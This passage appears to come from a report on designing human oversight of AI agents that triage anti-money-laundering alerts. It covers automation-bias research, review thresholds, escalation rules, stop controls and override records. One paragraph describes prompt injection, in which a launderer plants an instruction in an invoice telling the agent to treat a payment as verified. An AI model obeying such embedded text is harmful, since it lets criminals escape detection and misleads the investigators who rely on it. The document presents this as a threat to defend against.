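No published experiment seems to have tested whether financial-crime investigators catch a language model's mistakes. The closest studies collected opinions. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), experts rated the efficiency gains from a system that drafts suspicious activity reports at 3.06, or 61%. Analysts at OCBC told Zhang and colleagues that a model's narratives let them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible before committing to a full investigation. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) found that human advisers endorsed 13 to 14% of high-risk investment scenarios, while AI models endorsed almost none. That result may encourage a bank to trust a model, but the study did not ask the advisers to check a model's work.

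The evidence on doctors is better because researchers have planted errors in the advice that doctors receive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had received 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the others could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

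That gap understates the harm from flawed advice, because the scores also include three cases with sound advice. If scores on those three were unaffected, the doctors lost about 28 points on the others. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Experienced reviewers catch more of a model's mistakes, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A bank that has senior investigators confirm a model's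 findings can expect them to catch more errors than juniors would, but it can't assume they will catch most of them.

Whether people catch an error may depend as much on how it appears as on who is checking. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent. Participants readily recognised defects in the agent's code that made an automatic check fail, but they often missed defects that passed the automatic checks, while feeling highly confident. They had reviewed the code, but with generic checks that could not have exposed the fault. Wrongly closed alerts resemble the defects that passed, because nothing flags the mistake when an agent dismisses a launderer, and every citation in the file may be valid.

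These results apply only partly to banks. The doctors saw errors in half their cases, whereas the invented bank's agent is wrong in 14 of 7,000 proposed closures. Reviewers who almost never find a mistake will probably stop looking for one, so investigators may do worse than the doctors. A participant in interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues said they left the AI to get on with the work after seeing that it did a good job.

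Investigators may do better in another respect, because they work in their own field and answer for the result. They may also get feedback from quality checks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Many of the nine tested online workers with no stake in the task. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the few studies that found bias in such experts had much weaker evidence for it. But the Pakistani doctors were also experts working in their own field, and the planted errors still misled them. It would be reckless to assume that investigators will catch more than half of the model's mistakes without measuring how many they catch.

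### Who goes first

A screen can show the agent's recommendation first, show the evidence first, or hide the recommendation until the investigator has recorded a provisional disposition. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to decide before seeing it. Showing the evidence first is a weaker measure, since an investigator can scroll past it.

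In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if doctors see an AI's analysis of a case before or after giving their own. They randomly assigned 70 doctors to two groups, both using an assistant built on GPT-4. One group saw the assistant's analysis first, and the other wrote down their answers, then saw the analysis and could revise. The doctors who saw the analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% after. The three-point difference between the groups' final scores was not statistically significant, but the doctors who saw the analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps.

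This trial is weak evidence that a bank should show investigators the recommendation first. The assistant on its own scored at least as well as either group, so doctors who deferred to it usually gained. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order is better for catching them. Even with an assistant this accurate, doctors who answered first and then saw its analysis did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases, though they improved in 52.

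People who commit to an answer can still abandon it after seeing an AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their minds about whether the figure was above 25%. They corrected a mistake 29 times and gave up a correct judgement 38 times. Time pressure didn't make them give up correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

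In Everett and colleagues' trial, recording a judgement first added 57 seconds (about 9%) to an average case, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among doctors who followed the instructions, it added 92 seconds (about 15%). In return for the extra time, a bank learns what the investigator thought before the agent could influence them.

The investigator's answer can also influence the agent. In the doctors' trial, participants who answered first pasted their answers into the assistant along with the case. In a sample of cases, the assistant's list then included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it worked alone. A bank can avoid this without losing time by having the agent finish its proposal before it receives the investigator's.

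### What to show and what to hide

Without the risk score, analysts took a third longer per decision on the 2021 figures and, excluding the assumed time for escalations, about 15% longer on the 2022 figures. Because the two experiments gave conflicting results on whether the score helps, a bank could reasonably hide it until the investigator has formed a view and then show it as a prompt to look again.

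A bank could also withhold the AI's output only when the model is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced mistakes overall but increased false negatives. In a financial-crime investigation, a false negative means closing an alert on an actual launderer, which is the kind of mistake a bank most wants to avoid.

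Telling people how reliable a recommendation is looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a reliability rating with a traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

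An investigator can read a traffic light in a second or two, although a red one should lead to more work. The traffic light may perform worse at a bank than in the researchers' test, because they inserted the errors by hand, which gave other models a fair chance of spotting them. If an agent closes an alert because a record is missing from the file, three other models reading the same file may all rate that decision green.

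Evidence against a recommendation should be prominent, but more text won't necessarily help. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which a language model's analysis of a recommendation did not significantly improve people's decisions, whether shown all at once or in sequence. Everett and colleagues gave both groups of doctors access to a synthesis of points for and against each diagnosis, so the effect of the synthesis alone is unknown.

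*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of presenting the work of a web-browsing agent. People found the most errors when they saw a list of what the task required and what the agent had assumed, and the fewest when they saw a flowchart of its steps. Those who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The OCBC analysts' quick plausibility check has the same weakness, because a wrong account can be plausible.

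The researchers then built a complete interface around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Each of these studies had only 12 participants, so a moderate gain in accuracy could have gone undetected. Still, if a bank surveys its investigators about a new interface, they may say it works well when it has only made them more confident.

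Dissanayake and colleagues' result suggests a more specific remedy, turning silent errors into visible failures. The florist's record contains a register search that timed out and a news search that never ran. A screen could show both in red above the recommendation and block the closure until someone repeats the searches or explains why they don't matter. If this adds ten seconds to each of the invented bank's 7,000 monthly reviews, the total is about 19 hours a month. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. This favours direct links to source records, like those in the FIS agent.

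Disagreeing with the model should be as easy as agreeing with it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Many review screens probably have this flaw, because investigators can accept a closure with one button but must fill in a form to object. A bank can instead ask for a short reason for either decision.

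### Slower review and coverage

Supporters of automation reply that time spent on one alert is unavailable for another, which is true if the bank's staff is fixed. In that case, a screen that makes each review take 9% longer has to raise the share of mistakes caught by more than 9%, for instance from 30% to at least 33%, to catch more mistakes overall. That seems achievable, but the 2022 explanations didn't do it. They slowed the analysts by 12 to 31% with no measurable gain.

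Much slower reviews are harder to defend. Suppose the invented bank has 117 hours a month for checking its 7,000 proposed closures. At one minute each, investigators can check them all, and if they catch 30% of the 14 mistakes, they find about four. At five minutes each, they can check only 1,400. A random 1,400 would contain about three mistakes, so investigators would find fewer even if they caught every one.

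The slower review catches more mistakes if the bank can tell which closures are most likely to be wrong. If the riskiest 1,400 contained ten of the 14 mistakes, investigators who caught 80% of them would find eight, twice as many as the hurried reviewers. These catch rates are invented, and a bank would have to measure its own, for example with seeded cases. It would also have to accept that nobody looks at the other 5,600 alerts before they close, which would move it from assisted review to tiered automation.

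## Which alerts need a person, and when to escalate

A bank that stops confirming every closure has to decide which alerts an investigator still sees. It can use two kinds of trigger. A fixed trigger sends an alert to a person whenever a stated condition is met, however low the model's risk estimate. An estimated trigger does so based on the probability that the alert deserves a report, the cost of a review, and the chance that the review will help. Fixed triggers are for decisions that require a person because of the law or the stakes, and for cases where the model's probability can't be trusted.

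### Fixed triggers

A possible sanctions match needs a person because the bank may be unable to recover the payment once it leaves. In the United States, a bank can also be liable for a prohibited payment even if it did not know the payment was prohibited. The bank has to define "possible". For instance, it could let software clear a match when two reliable identifiers differ and send every other match to an investigator.

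Politically exposed customers are people in prominent public positions, along with their families and close associates. A bribe to an official can look like a consultancy fee or a family gift, so the investigator has to judge whether the money fits the person's career. McKinsey considers AI weaker at this kind of judgement.

A proposed report needs human review partly because the customer can't correct it. The bank must keep the report secret, so if the agent confuses two people with the same name, nobody outside the bank will point out the mistake. Customers do notice an account restriction, but by then they may have missed a rent payment or a payroll.

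Missing data is harder to turn into a trigger, because almost every file lacks something. If a fifth of the invented bank's 7,000 proposed closures had a gap, investigators would have 1,400 extra alerts to review. At five minutes each, that would use up all of the 117 hours a month in the earlier example. Torres and colleagues' counterfactual checks could narrow the trigger, because they can identify which missing facts would materially change the recommendation. For the florist, the bank could run the agent again assuming that Larkmere belongs to a relative. If the agent then proposed escalation, the missing ownership record would matter enough for a person to review the alert.

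When a tool fails, the agent should first try again, because many failures last only minutes. If the company register is down all morning, the bank should keep the affected alerts open until the register is back, instead of sending hundreds to investigators who can't search it either. If the search still fails after a set time, the alert should go to a person, who may have another source.

Alerts with conflicting evidence need a person because an AI agent may choose one version and write as if the matter were settled. For example, a customer's file might list them as a retired teacher while their account receives a salary from a shipping company. An investigator can ask the branch which record is out of date.

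Probability scores are unreliable for unfamiliar patterns because the bank calibrated them on past alerts. A score of 0.2% means little for a payment product launched last week. The bank can send people every alert on a new product, country or customer type until it has enough results to test the model there. Software can also measure how much an alert differs from those in the calibration data, although it may miss a new scheme that resembles ordinary activity.

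Customers write some of the evidence that an agent reads, including payment references and invoices. A launderer could put an instruction in an invoice, such as to treat the payment as already verified, and an agent built on a language model may follow it. The bank should use separate software to look for such text, because an agent that has followed the instruction can't be relied on to report it. If the software finds any, the investigator should ignore the agent's probability and treat the attempt as grounds for suspicion, since honest customers have little reason to write instructions for a bank's AI.

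A bank can also require a positive reason for every automatic closure, much as Tsegai and colleagues do in their security system. Their instructions allow an alert to be dismissed if it contains nothing anomalous, but a bank could rarely use that reason because monitoring raises an alert only when something looks abnormal. So the bank's agent would need to find an innocent explanation and cite the record that supports it.

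### The threshold formula

Suppose that no fixed trigger applies and the agent proposes to close an alert. Let p be the calibrated probability that the alert deserves a report, L the cost of missing it, d the chance that a reviewer catches the mistake, and c the cost of the review. Closing the alert without a review has an expected cost of p × L. A review reduces that cost by p × d × L, so it is worthwhile when

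p × d × L > c, or p > c / (d × L).

If a review costs $30, a miss costs $10,000 and the reviewer catches 90% of mistakes, the threshold for review is a 30 / (0.9 × 10,000), or about 0.33%, chance of a mistake. The average chance among the invented bank's proposed closures is 0.2%, so reviewing one at random costs $30 and saves an expected $18. But if the riskiest 1,400 closures contain ten of the 14 mistakes, as in the earlier example, their average chance is 0.71% and each review saves an expected $64 or so. Reviewing one of the other 5,600 saves about $6.

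The bank has to use calibrated probabilities here. The language model in the earlier calibration example gave all 7,000 closures a 5% chance of deserving a report. With that figure, the bank would review every one.

The threshold is also sensitive to the other inputs:

| Cost of review | Cost of a miss | Catch rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $10,000 | 90% | 0.33% |
| $30 | $10,000 | 30% | 1% |
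| $6 | $10,000 | 30% | 0.2% |
| $30 | $1,000 | 90% | 3.3% |

A catch rate of 90% is optimistic, given how often doctors and radiologists accepted planted errors. At a catch rate of 30%, the threshold rises to 1%, and a $30 review is no longer worth its cost on average, even for the riskiest 1,400 closures. Under this formula, fewer reviews are worthwhile when reviewers miss more errors, so a bank that gets this result should improve its reviews before it cuts them.

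A quick review that costs $6 and catches 30% of mistakes is worthwhile once the chance of a mistake reaches 0.2%. Above 0.4%, the careful $30 review is better because the extra mistakes it catches are worth more than the extra $24, so a bank could use both. The bank should also count reviewers' own errors. If they wrongly escalate 2% of innocent alerts, at $150 each, a review costs almost $3 more and the first threshold in the table rises to about 0.37%.

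The legal duty to report limits this kind of trade-off, because the American SAR rule has no exception for suspicions that cost more to investigate than they are worth. A bank can use the formula to decide where to look for suspicious activity, but it must still act on any suspicion it already has.

The cost of a miss is also the easiest input to abuse. A bank that counts only its own likely losses may enter $1,000 and ignore the people the launderer defrauded. The threshold then rises to 3.3%, so the agent may close an alert with a one in 31 chance of deserving a report. A supervisor could reasonably ask whether the evidence behind that probability was already grounds for suspicion. The bank can guard against this by using the formula only to add reviews to those the fixed triggers require, and by capping the probability at which an alert can be closed automatically, whatever the cost estimate.

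### Evidence that expires

A threshold that was sound when it was set may be wrong six months later. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, treats permission to automate as lapsing without recent evidence. The firm sets a maximum error rate for automatic decisions and randomly checks past decisions to get a cautious upper estimate of the actual rate. It then adds an allowance for change, which grows as the checks age. If the total exceeds the maximum, people take over the decisions again.

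Suppose a bank accepts an error rate of 1%, its checks give an upper estimate of 0.6%, and it allows for the rate to worsen by 0.1 percentage points a month. If the checks are three months old on average, the total is 0.9% and the agent may continue. At five months it is 1.1% and the agent must stop. Someone at the bank has to choose the monthly allowance and defend it. Deng proves that past records alone can't determine it, because the same records are compatible with a current error rate of either 0% or 100%.

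Deng tested the method on three public datasets with simulated checks. With no allowance for change, software decided 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of events, but people still had to review 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1%, because checking an automatic decision also counts as a review. On the third dataset, which covers cryptocurrency, more of the reviews were checks on the software's decisions than cases it had left to people. A bank that budgets only for the cases its software passes to staff will underestimate the work.

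### Learning to defer

A threshold based on the model's uncertainty sends people the alerts that are hardest for the model, but these may be just as hard for people. Learning to defer addresses this by training a system to choose whether the model or a particular person should decide each case. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, trace the method to a 2018 proposal. During training, the system receives a penalty when it keeps a case and the model gets it wrong. Handing a case over brings a fixed penalty, plus another if the person gets it wrong. The system learns to hand over a case when the person's expected error penalty is lower than the model's by more than the fixed penalty.

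To learn where a person would do better, the system needs data on what the person would have decided. Leitão and colleagues object that firms don't have this data for most cases. In their example of an online retailer, fraud analysts see only the hardest purchases, perhaps 5% of the total. The invented bank would have no human decisions on alerts that its agent had closed alone. It could try to predict those decisions from the alerts that people did review, but those alerts are different, so the predictions may be wrong for the alerts the agent closed. The bank also couldn't retrain the system on records from normal use.

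Leitão and colleagues add that some versions train the model to specialise in the cases it keeps. Such a model gives poor advice on the cases it hands over and can't handle them itself when investigators are absent. The early methods also didn't account for workload, so they would send every alert to the best investigator.

Workload affects who should review an alert. Suppose Ana is right on 90% of shell-company alerts and 92% of cash alerts, and Ben is right on 70% and 88%. Ana is better at both, but there is one alert of each type and each person can take only one. If Ana takes the cash alert and Ben takes the shell-company alert, the expected number of correct decisions is 1.62. If they swap, it is 1.78. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best assignment can always be found by subtracting an amount set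 for each person from their accuracy, to account for their limited time, and giving each alert to the person with the highest result. If we subtract ten percentage points for Ana and none for Ben, she gets the shell-company alert (80 to his 70) and he gets the cash alert (88 to her 82).

### FiFAR and DeCCaF

Researchers at Feedzai tested versions that account for workload. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) uses a dataset built from a million synthetic bank account applications and the decisions of 50 synthetic analysts. Each analyst's chance of error depended on the application and usually on a model's fraud score. Some analysts relied heavily on the score, some considered few facts, and some were more likely to wrongly reject older customers. The 300 test scenarios varied the workload, the number of absent analysts and the mix of analysts on the team.

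In the simplest method, software declined the 5% of applications with the highest scores, gave the next highest to analysts at random and accepted the rest. Two other methods predicted each analyst's errors. One assigned each application in turn to the analyst with the lowest expected loss, and the other used linear programming to find the best assignment for a whole batch. The loss weighted a missed fraud about 19 times as heavily as a wrongly declined customer. The model alone had a loss of 918.

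| Analysts on the team | Loss with random assignment | Loss with linear programming |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 746–768 | 765–789 |
| Standard | 731–742 | 773–788 |
| Rely heavily on the score | 813–816 | 783–810 |
| Consider few facts | 752–766 | 737–755 |
| Biased against older customers | 712–736 | 682–714 |

Adding people helped in all these scenarios, but with a mixed team the simplest method beat both methods that modelled the analysts. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to show which analysts would miss them. The more elaborate assignment method performed best when the whole team had the same simple habit. A bank has even fewer confirmed launderers to learn from, and its investigators probably don't all share one habit.

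A year later, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) introduced DeCCaF. One model estimates the probability of fraud. Another estimates how likely each analyst is to be right, and can be trained with only one analyst's decision on each past case. A solver then assigns a batch of alerts to minimise the expected cost of errors within everyone's workload limits.

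In tests with nine synthetic analysts in six fraud scenarios, DeCCaF cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% and beat an established learning-to-defer method in five scenarios. In the sixth, the result was inconclusive, and DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. In the two scenarios that put the highest relative cost on missed fraud, its estimates of which decisions an analyst would get right were worse than chance. Banks would probably also put a high cost on missed money laundering.

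DeCCaF partly addresses the objection about missing decisions because it doesn't require analysts to review each other's cases. But its synthetic analysts had seen a random share of the alerts, and the researchers knew the right answer to every one. A bank whose agent closes most alerts alone has neither a random sample of analyst decisions nor a full set of right answers.

Later work relaxes other assumptions. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the number of expert decisions needed for training by choosing which experts to ask. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang and Montreuil (2026) allow for staff who come and go and whose accuracy changes over time, and their method learns only from the person who handled each case. Zhang and Rosewarne (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model people who tire as their workload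 grows. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, show that a larger team makes the task harder because the system has to learn whose decisions to rely on. Wu and colleagues' system learns each person's strengths as it assigns work, but it assumes that the right answer arrives after each decision, whereas a bank may wait years for that answer or never get it.

On this evidence, a bank should start with fixed triggers and a calibrated threshold, and assign alerts according to investigators' known specialties. If it tries learning to defer, it should first compare the system with random assignment on its own alerts. The DeCCaF researchers warn that a skilled analyst who receives all the hardest cases will appear to perform badly. They suggest giving every analyst some random cases, which would allow a fair comparison and supply data for retraining.

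### When more review lowers detection

A simulation published in September 2026 seems to support less review. In *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) modelled three layers of software that detect computer attacks and a team that reviews the alerts. When the team's capacity rose from 12% of alerts to all of them, the share of attacks detected fell from 97.1% to 88.5%, but the share of harmless activity that led to action also fell, from 12.6% to 0.7%.

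Detection fell because the simulated reviewers dismissed a tenth of the attacks they saw. The software had flagged 98.4% of all attacks. The result depends on the system acting on every alert that nobody reviews. A bank may instead close those alerts. In that case, with the same figures, the system would detect about 11% of attacks when people reviewed 12% of alerts, and 88.5% when they reviewed all of them.

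The model also assumes that reviewers pick alerts at random, never tire and have constant accuracy, and that the detection layers fail independently. In Aljumaily and colleagues' equations, if the detection thresholds stay fixed, each extra review has the same effect as the last, so it is best to review everything or nothing, depending on the costs. This doesn't support their conclusion that the best amount of review lies between none and all. Reviewing only some alerts can be best if people start with the riskiest, because each further review is then worth less.

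The finding does apply to alerts that an agent wants to escalate. The invented bank's agent sends people 3,000 alerts, of which 186 deserve a report. If investigators recognise 90% of those 186, they wrongly close about 19, more than the 14 that the agent wrongly proposes to close. A bank that checks only the agent's closures would miss the investigators' mistakes. It could require a second person to agree before anyone closes an alert that the agent gave a high probability.

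### Who may decide, and what they receive

Escalation should move a decision to someone who can do something the previous person could not. At the invented bank, the agent may close alerts under written conditions and place temporary holds on payments. A Level 1 investigator may close an alert or open a case. A Level 2 investigator may close a case or recommend a report or restriction. The reporting officer decides on those recommendations. Senior managers approve relationships with political figures and the conditions under which the agent may close alerts.

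Anyone, including the agent, may escalate a case without permission, but only the person who receives it may send it back, with a written reason. Investigators also need a way to escalate past their own manager, in case the manager is responsible for income from the customer.

The full evidence record, including failed searches and evidence against the proposal, should go with the case. The sender adds the trigger that applied, the question that needs an answer, any hold on the customer's money and the deadline. "Who owns Larkmere, and what did it buy?" is more useful to a Level 2 investigator than "please review". Earlier conclusions can go below the evidence so that the next person can form a view first. The record should also list who is allowed to know about the case, because a careless call to the branch could alert the customer.

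The deadline should stay the same as the case moves between reviewers. If every transfer restarted a five-day limit, four transfers could use up most of the 30 days the bank has to file a SAR. The invented bank counts from the day the agent first finds grounds for suspicion. Level 2 must finish by day 15 and the reporting officer by day 20, which leaves ten days for corrections and filing.

### When nobody responds

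Payments allow much less time. On Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, a bank may hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night, then must execute or refuse it. A completed payment is final, and in 2025 the central bank's recovery scheme returned only 9% of the value in accepted fraud claims. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates this system, including a team of analysts and a rule that payments go through if nobody reviews them in time.

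When the analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day, 52% of alerts expired without a review, compared with 2% when the same number of hours was scheduled to match when alerts arrived. The researchers assumed the analysts' speed and accuracy, so the percentages won't transfer to a real bank, but the comparison suggests that a bank should check its shift pattern before it hires or automates.

For each type of alert, the bank has to decide what happens if nobody has answered it by the deadline. An unanswered laundering alert should stay open and pass to a named deputy, then to a manager, because the lack of an answer doesn't show that the customer is innocent. A payment with a possible sanctions match should stay on hold. The bank can't hold an instant payment while it waits for an answer, so it might refuse the riskiest unanswered payments and release the others. This will sometimes stop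 an honest customer's payment, and the bank should monitor how often.

### Who may stop the AI

Stopping the agent should be easier than restarting it. Any investigator who sees a repeated error should be able to suspend automatic closures for that type of alert, and a duty manager should be able to suspend all automatic closures. The head of compliance should authorise the restart after someone independent of the agent's developers has tested the correction. The bank also has to re-examine the alerts that the faulty version closed, because stopping the agent doesn't reopen them.

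A stop button is of little use if the bank can't handle the alerts without the agent. Reviewing 7,000 extra alerts a month at five minutes each takes about 28 staff hours per working day, or roughly four more investigators. The bank needs to know in advance who they would be. Otherwise, a manager who suspects a fault will be tempted to leave the agent running.

### Surges in alerts

A shortage of one or two analysts can greatly increase the share of alerts that expire. In the Pix simulation, one rule used a fixed alert threshold and blocked the highest-scoring payments. Under this rule, 2% of alerts expired with six analysts, 19% with five, 59% with four and 77% with three. Zeimarani and colleagues also tested a rule that raised the threshold as the queue grew. With three analysts, 12% of its alerts expired, and it stopped 40% of the value of fraudulent payments before they went through,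 compared with 24% under the fixed rule. Total losses were about the same, because the fixed rule held back more of the stolen money later, as it moved between criminals' accounts. With six analysts, losses were much lower under the fixed rule, at 12% compared with 22%.

Raising a threshold during a surge can therefore be sensible for payments. If nobody will look at an alert before it expires, it is better for analysts to review a riskier one. The review formula also supports a higher threshold, because an extra review that displaces another might really cost $60 instead of $30, which would double the threshold to 0.67%.

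That reasoning is weaker for laundering alerts, which can wait. Suppose the invented bank's alerts double for a month, so that 6,000 need a person and 372 of those deserve a report, but the team can review only 3,000. If a manager raises the threshold until the other 3,000 close automatically, and those contain a quarter of the suspicious alerts, the bank closes 93 alerts it should have reported. If the manager leaves the 3,000 open in a queue, the bank can still report the suspicious ones, though it may be late. FFIEC's warning against setting alert volumes solely to match staffing applies here too.

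When alerts surge, the bank should first sort the queue by risk, adjust shifts to match when alerts arrive and bring in trained staff from other teams. If it still has to raise a threshold, a named senior manager should approve the change in writing, with an end date. The software should list the alerts that would have gone to investigators under the old threshold, so that they can review them later. A criminal may also cause a surge deliberately, triggering thousands of harmless alerts to hide among them.

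Automation may free less time for surges than banks expect. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) cites Nasdaq Verafin's estimate that false positives take up about 27% of financial-crime teams' hours. If that is right, an agent that handled every false positive perfectly would let the same staff take on about 37% more of their other work.

### The decision table

The invented bank combines these rules in one table and applies the first row that fits. The bank chooses each time limit and has to justify it, except where the law sets one.

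| Situation | Who decides | Time limit | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible sanctions match | Sanctions specialist | Before the payment moves | Payment stays on hold; duty manager takes over |
| Suspected fraud on an instant payment | Fraud investigator | Within the legal hold period | Refuse the riskiest payments, release the rest |
| Suspected manipulation of the agent's input | Level 2, without the agent's score | Same day | Agent stops closing that customer's alerts; duty manager takes over |
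| Proposed report | Reporting officer | Day 20 after grounds for suspicion | Deputy, then head of compliance |
| Proposed account restriction or exit | Reporting officer | Two working days | Deputy decides; no automatic restriction |
| Politically exposed customer | Level 2; senior manager for the relationship | Five working days | Stays open; passes to a deputy |
| Unfamiliar pattern | Level 2 | Five working days | Stays open; passes to a deputy |
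| Important data missing, evidence in conflict, or a search that keeps failing | Level 1 | Two working days | Stays open; passes to the team leader |
| Probability above 0.33%, or no innocent explanation on record | Level 1 | Five working days | Stays open; passes to the team leader |
| Everything else | Agent closes | None | Random checks later |

The florist's alert has a probability of 0.2%, so the threshold alone would let the agent close it. But the search for Larkmere's owners timed out. If it keeps failing, a Level 1 investigator gets the alert within two working days, with the failed search at the top of the record. If she learns from another source that the owner is the florist's brother, who doesn't trade in flowers, she opens a case, and the time limit for a possible report starts no later than that day.

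## What an override record should contain and what it shows

The agent proposed closing the alert on the florist, but the investigator overrode it and opened a case. If the bank logs only "override: yes", nobody can tell later whether the agent made a mistake or the investigator had information the agent lacked.

### Four kinds of disagreement

An investigator can change the agent's disposition by escalating an alert that the agent would close, as with the florist, or by closing one that it would escalate. Strictly speaking, only these changes are overrides. She can also keep the disposition but change the reasons. For instance, the agent might close an alert because June is wedding season, while she might close it because she has found the supplier's invoice. Or she can correct a fact, such as a wrong amount, and leave the rest alone.

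A single "override" tick box doesn't distinguish between those two. Suppose the invented bank treats the 3,000 alerts that the agent sends to people as recommendations to escalate. If investigators recognise 90% of the suspicious ones, they close about 2,833 alerts, nearly all correctly. They also escalate four of the 14 alerts that the agent wrongly proposed to close. The log contains 2,837 overrides in 10,000 alerts, or 28%. The rate would still be 28% if the investigators had caught all 14.

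A tick box also fails to record changed reasons and corrected facts. The first question in *AI Decision Review Guidelines*, a template for computer-security teams, is whether the AI's decision was correct. Reviewers who answer "no" must fill in the corrected outcome, the reason and any missing context, while an explanation is optional for those who answer "yes". An investigator who agrees with a closure but notices a false statement in the AI's reasoning would answer "yes", and the bank might never learn of the error. The agent could then make the same error in another customer's case, where it does affect the outcome.

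### The record, field by field

| Field | Contents | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| AI output as shown | The proposal, probability, evidence and warnings, as they appeared on the screen | Software |
| Human decision | The final disposition, the kind of disagreement, and the provisional view if the bank asks for one | Investigator |
| Reason code | One main code and, if needed, a second | Investigator |
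| Evidence relied on | The records that settled the matter, and whether the agent had them | Investigator selects, software checks |
| Free text | One or two sentences | Investigator |
| Time spent | Active time on the alert, and which records the investigator opened | Software |
| Reviewer's role | Level and specialism | Software |
| Versions | The model, instructions, closure policy and screen layout in use | Software |
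| Later outcome | What later reviewers decided, with dates | Software, as results arrive |

The bank has to save the AI output at the time, because the databases may change and the agent may write something different if it runs again next month. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) specifies an alert-investigation agent that may recommend dispositions but not close cases, and one of its conditions is an "evidence-preserving execution record". The bank should also record the screen layout, since an investigator may not have noticed a warning that was two clicks away.

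Recording the time spent can reveal three-second approvals, but a long time proves little because the investigator may have left the file open while doing something else. The list of records she opened is better evidence that she checked something. The security template has no fields for time, versions or later outcomes, but it has one for how confident reviewers are in their corrections, which a bank could usefully copy.

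The bank needs to record every review, including those in which the investigator agreed with the AI, so that it can compare agreements with overrides. If software fills in most of the fields, an investigator who agrees only has to click on the decisive evidence and enter a short reason.

When an investigator escalates an alert, a Level 2 colleague examines it, which gives the bank some evidence of whether she was right. But nobody looks again at an alert she closes after the agent recommended escalating it, unless the bank arranges a second check.

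### Reason codes

A short list is enough, provided that each code calls for a different response:

| Code | When to use it | Who should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The agent misstated a record it had | The agent's developers |
| Wrong inference | The facts were right but didn't support the conclusion | The agent's developers |
| Missing data | A relevant record existed, but the agent couldn't reach it or didn't look | Whoever manages the agent's searches and data access |
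| New information | The fact became available only after the agent had finished | Nobody, unless the agent should have waited |
| Policy disagreement | The agent applied the bank's policy correctly, but the investigator thinks the policy gives the wrong answer | The policy's owner |
| Other | None of these fits | Whoever maintains the list |

The first two codes are model errors. The investigator can check whether one applies by asking if a competent colleague with the same records and policy would have agreed with the agent. Software can help her separate missing data from new information by comparing the date of the decisive record with the time the agent ran.

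Policy disagreements need their own code because the model may have done exactly what the bank told it to do. Suppose the closure policy accepts any explanation on file that is less than three years old, and an investigator refuses to rely on one that is 35 months old. If the bank records a model error, its developers may teach the agent to break the policy. (How the bank should use overrides as training data is a separate problem.)

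### A completed record

The Level 1 investigator's record of the florist's alert might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI output as shown | Close; 0.2% probability; failed register search in red above the recommendation (saved screen 0417) |
| Human decision | Provisional view: escalate. Final: escalate to Level 2. Kind: escalated what the AI would close |
| Reason code | Main: missing data. Second: wrong inference |
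| Evidence relied on | Commercial company database, entry for Larkmere (not available to the agent); payment T-105 (available to the agent) |
| Free text | "Larkmere belongs to the customer's brother and sells building materials. The agent treated a payment reference as proof of an invoice." |
| Time spent | 11 minutes; opened K-03, A-12, T-101 to T-105 |
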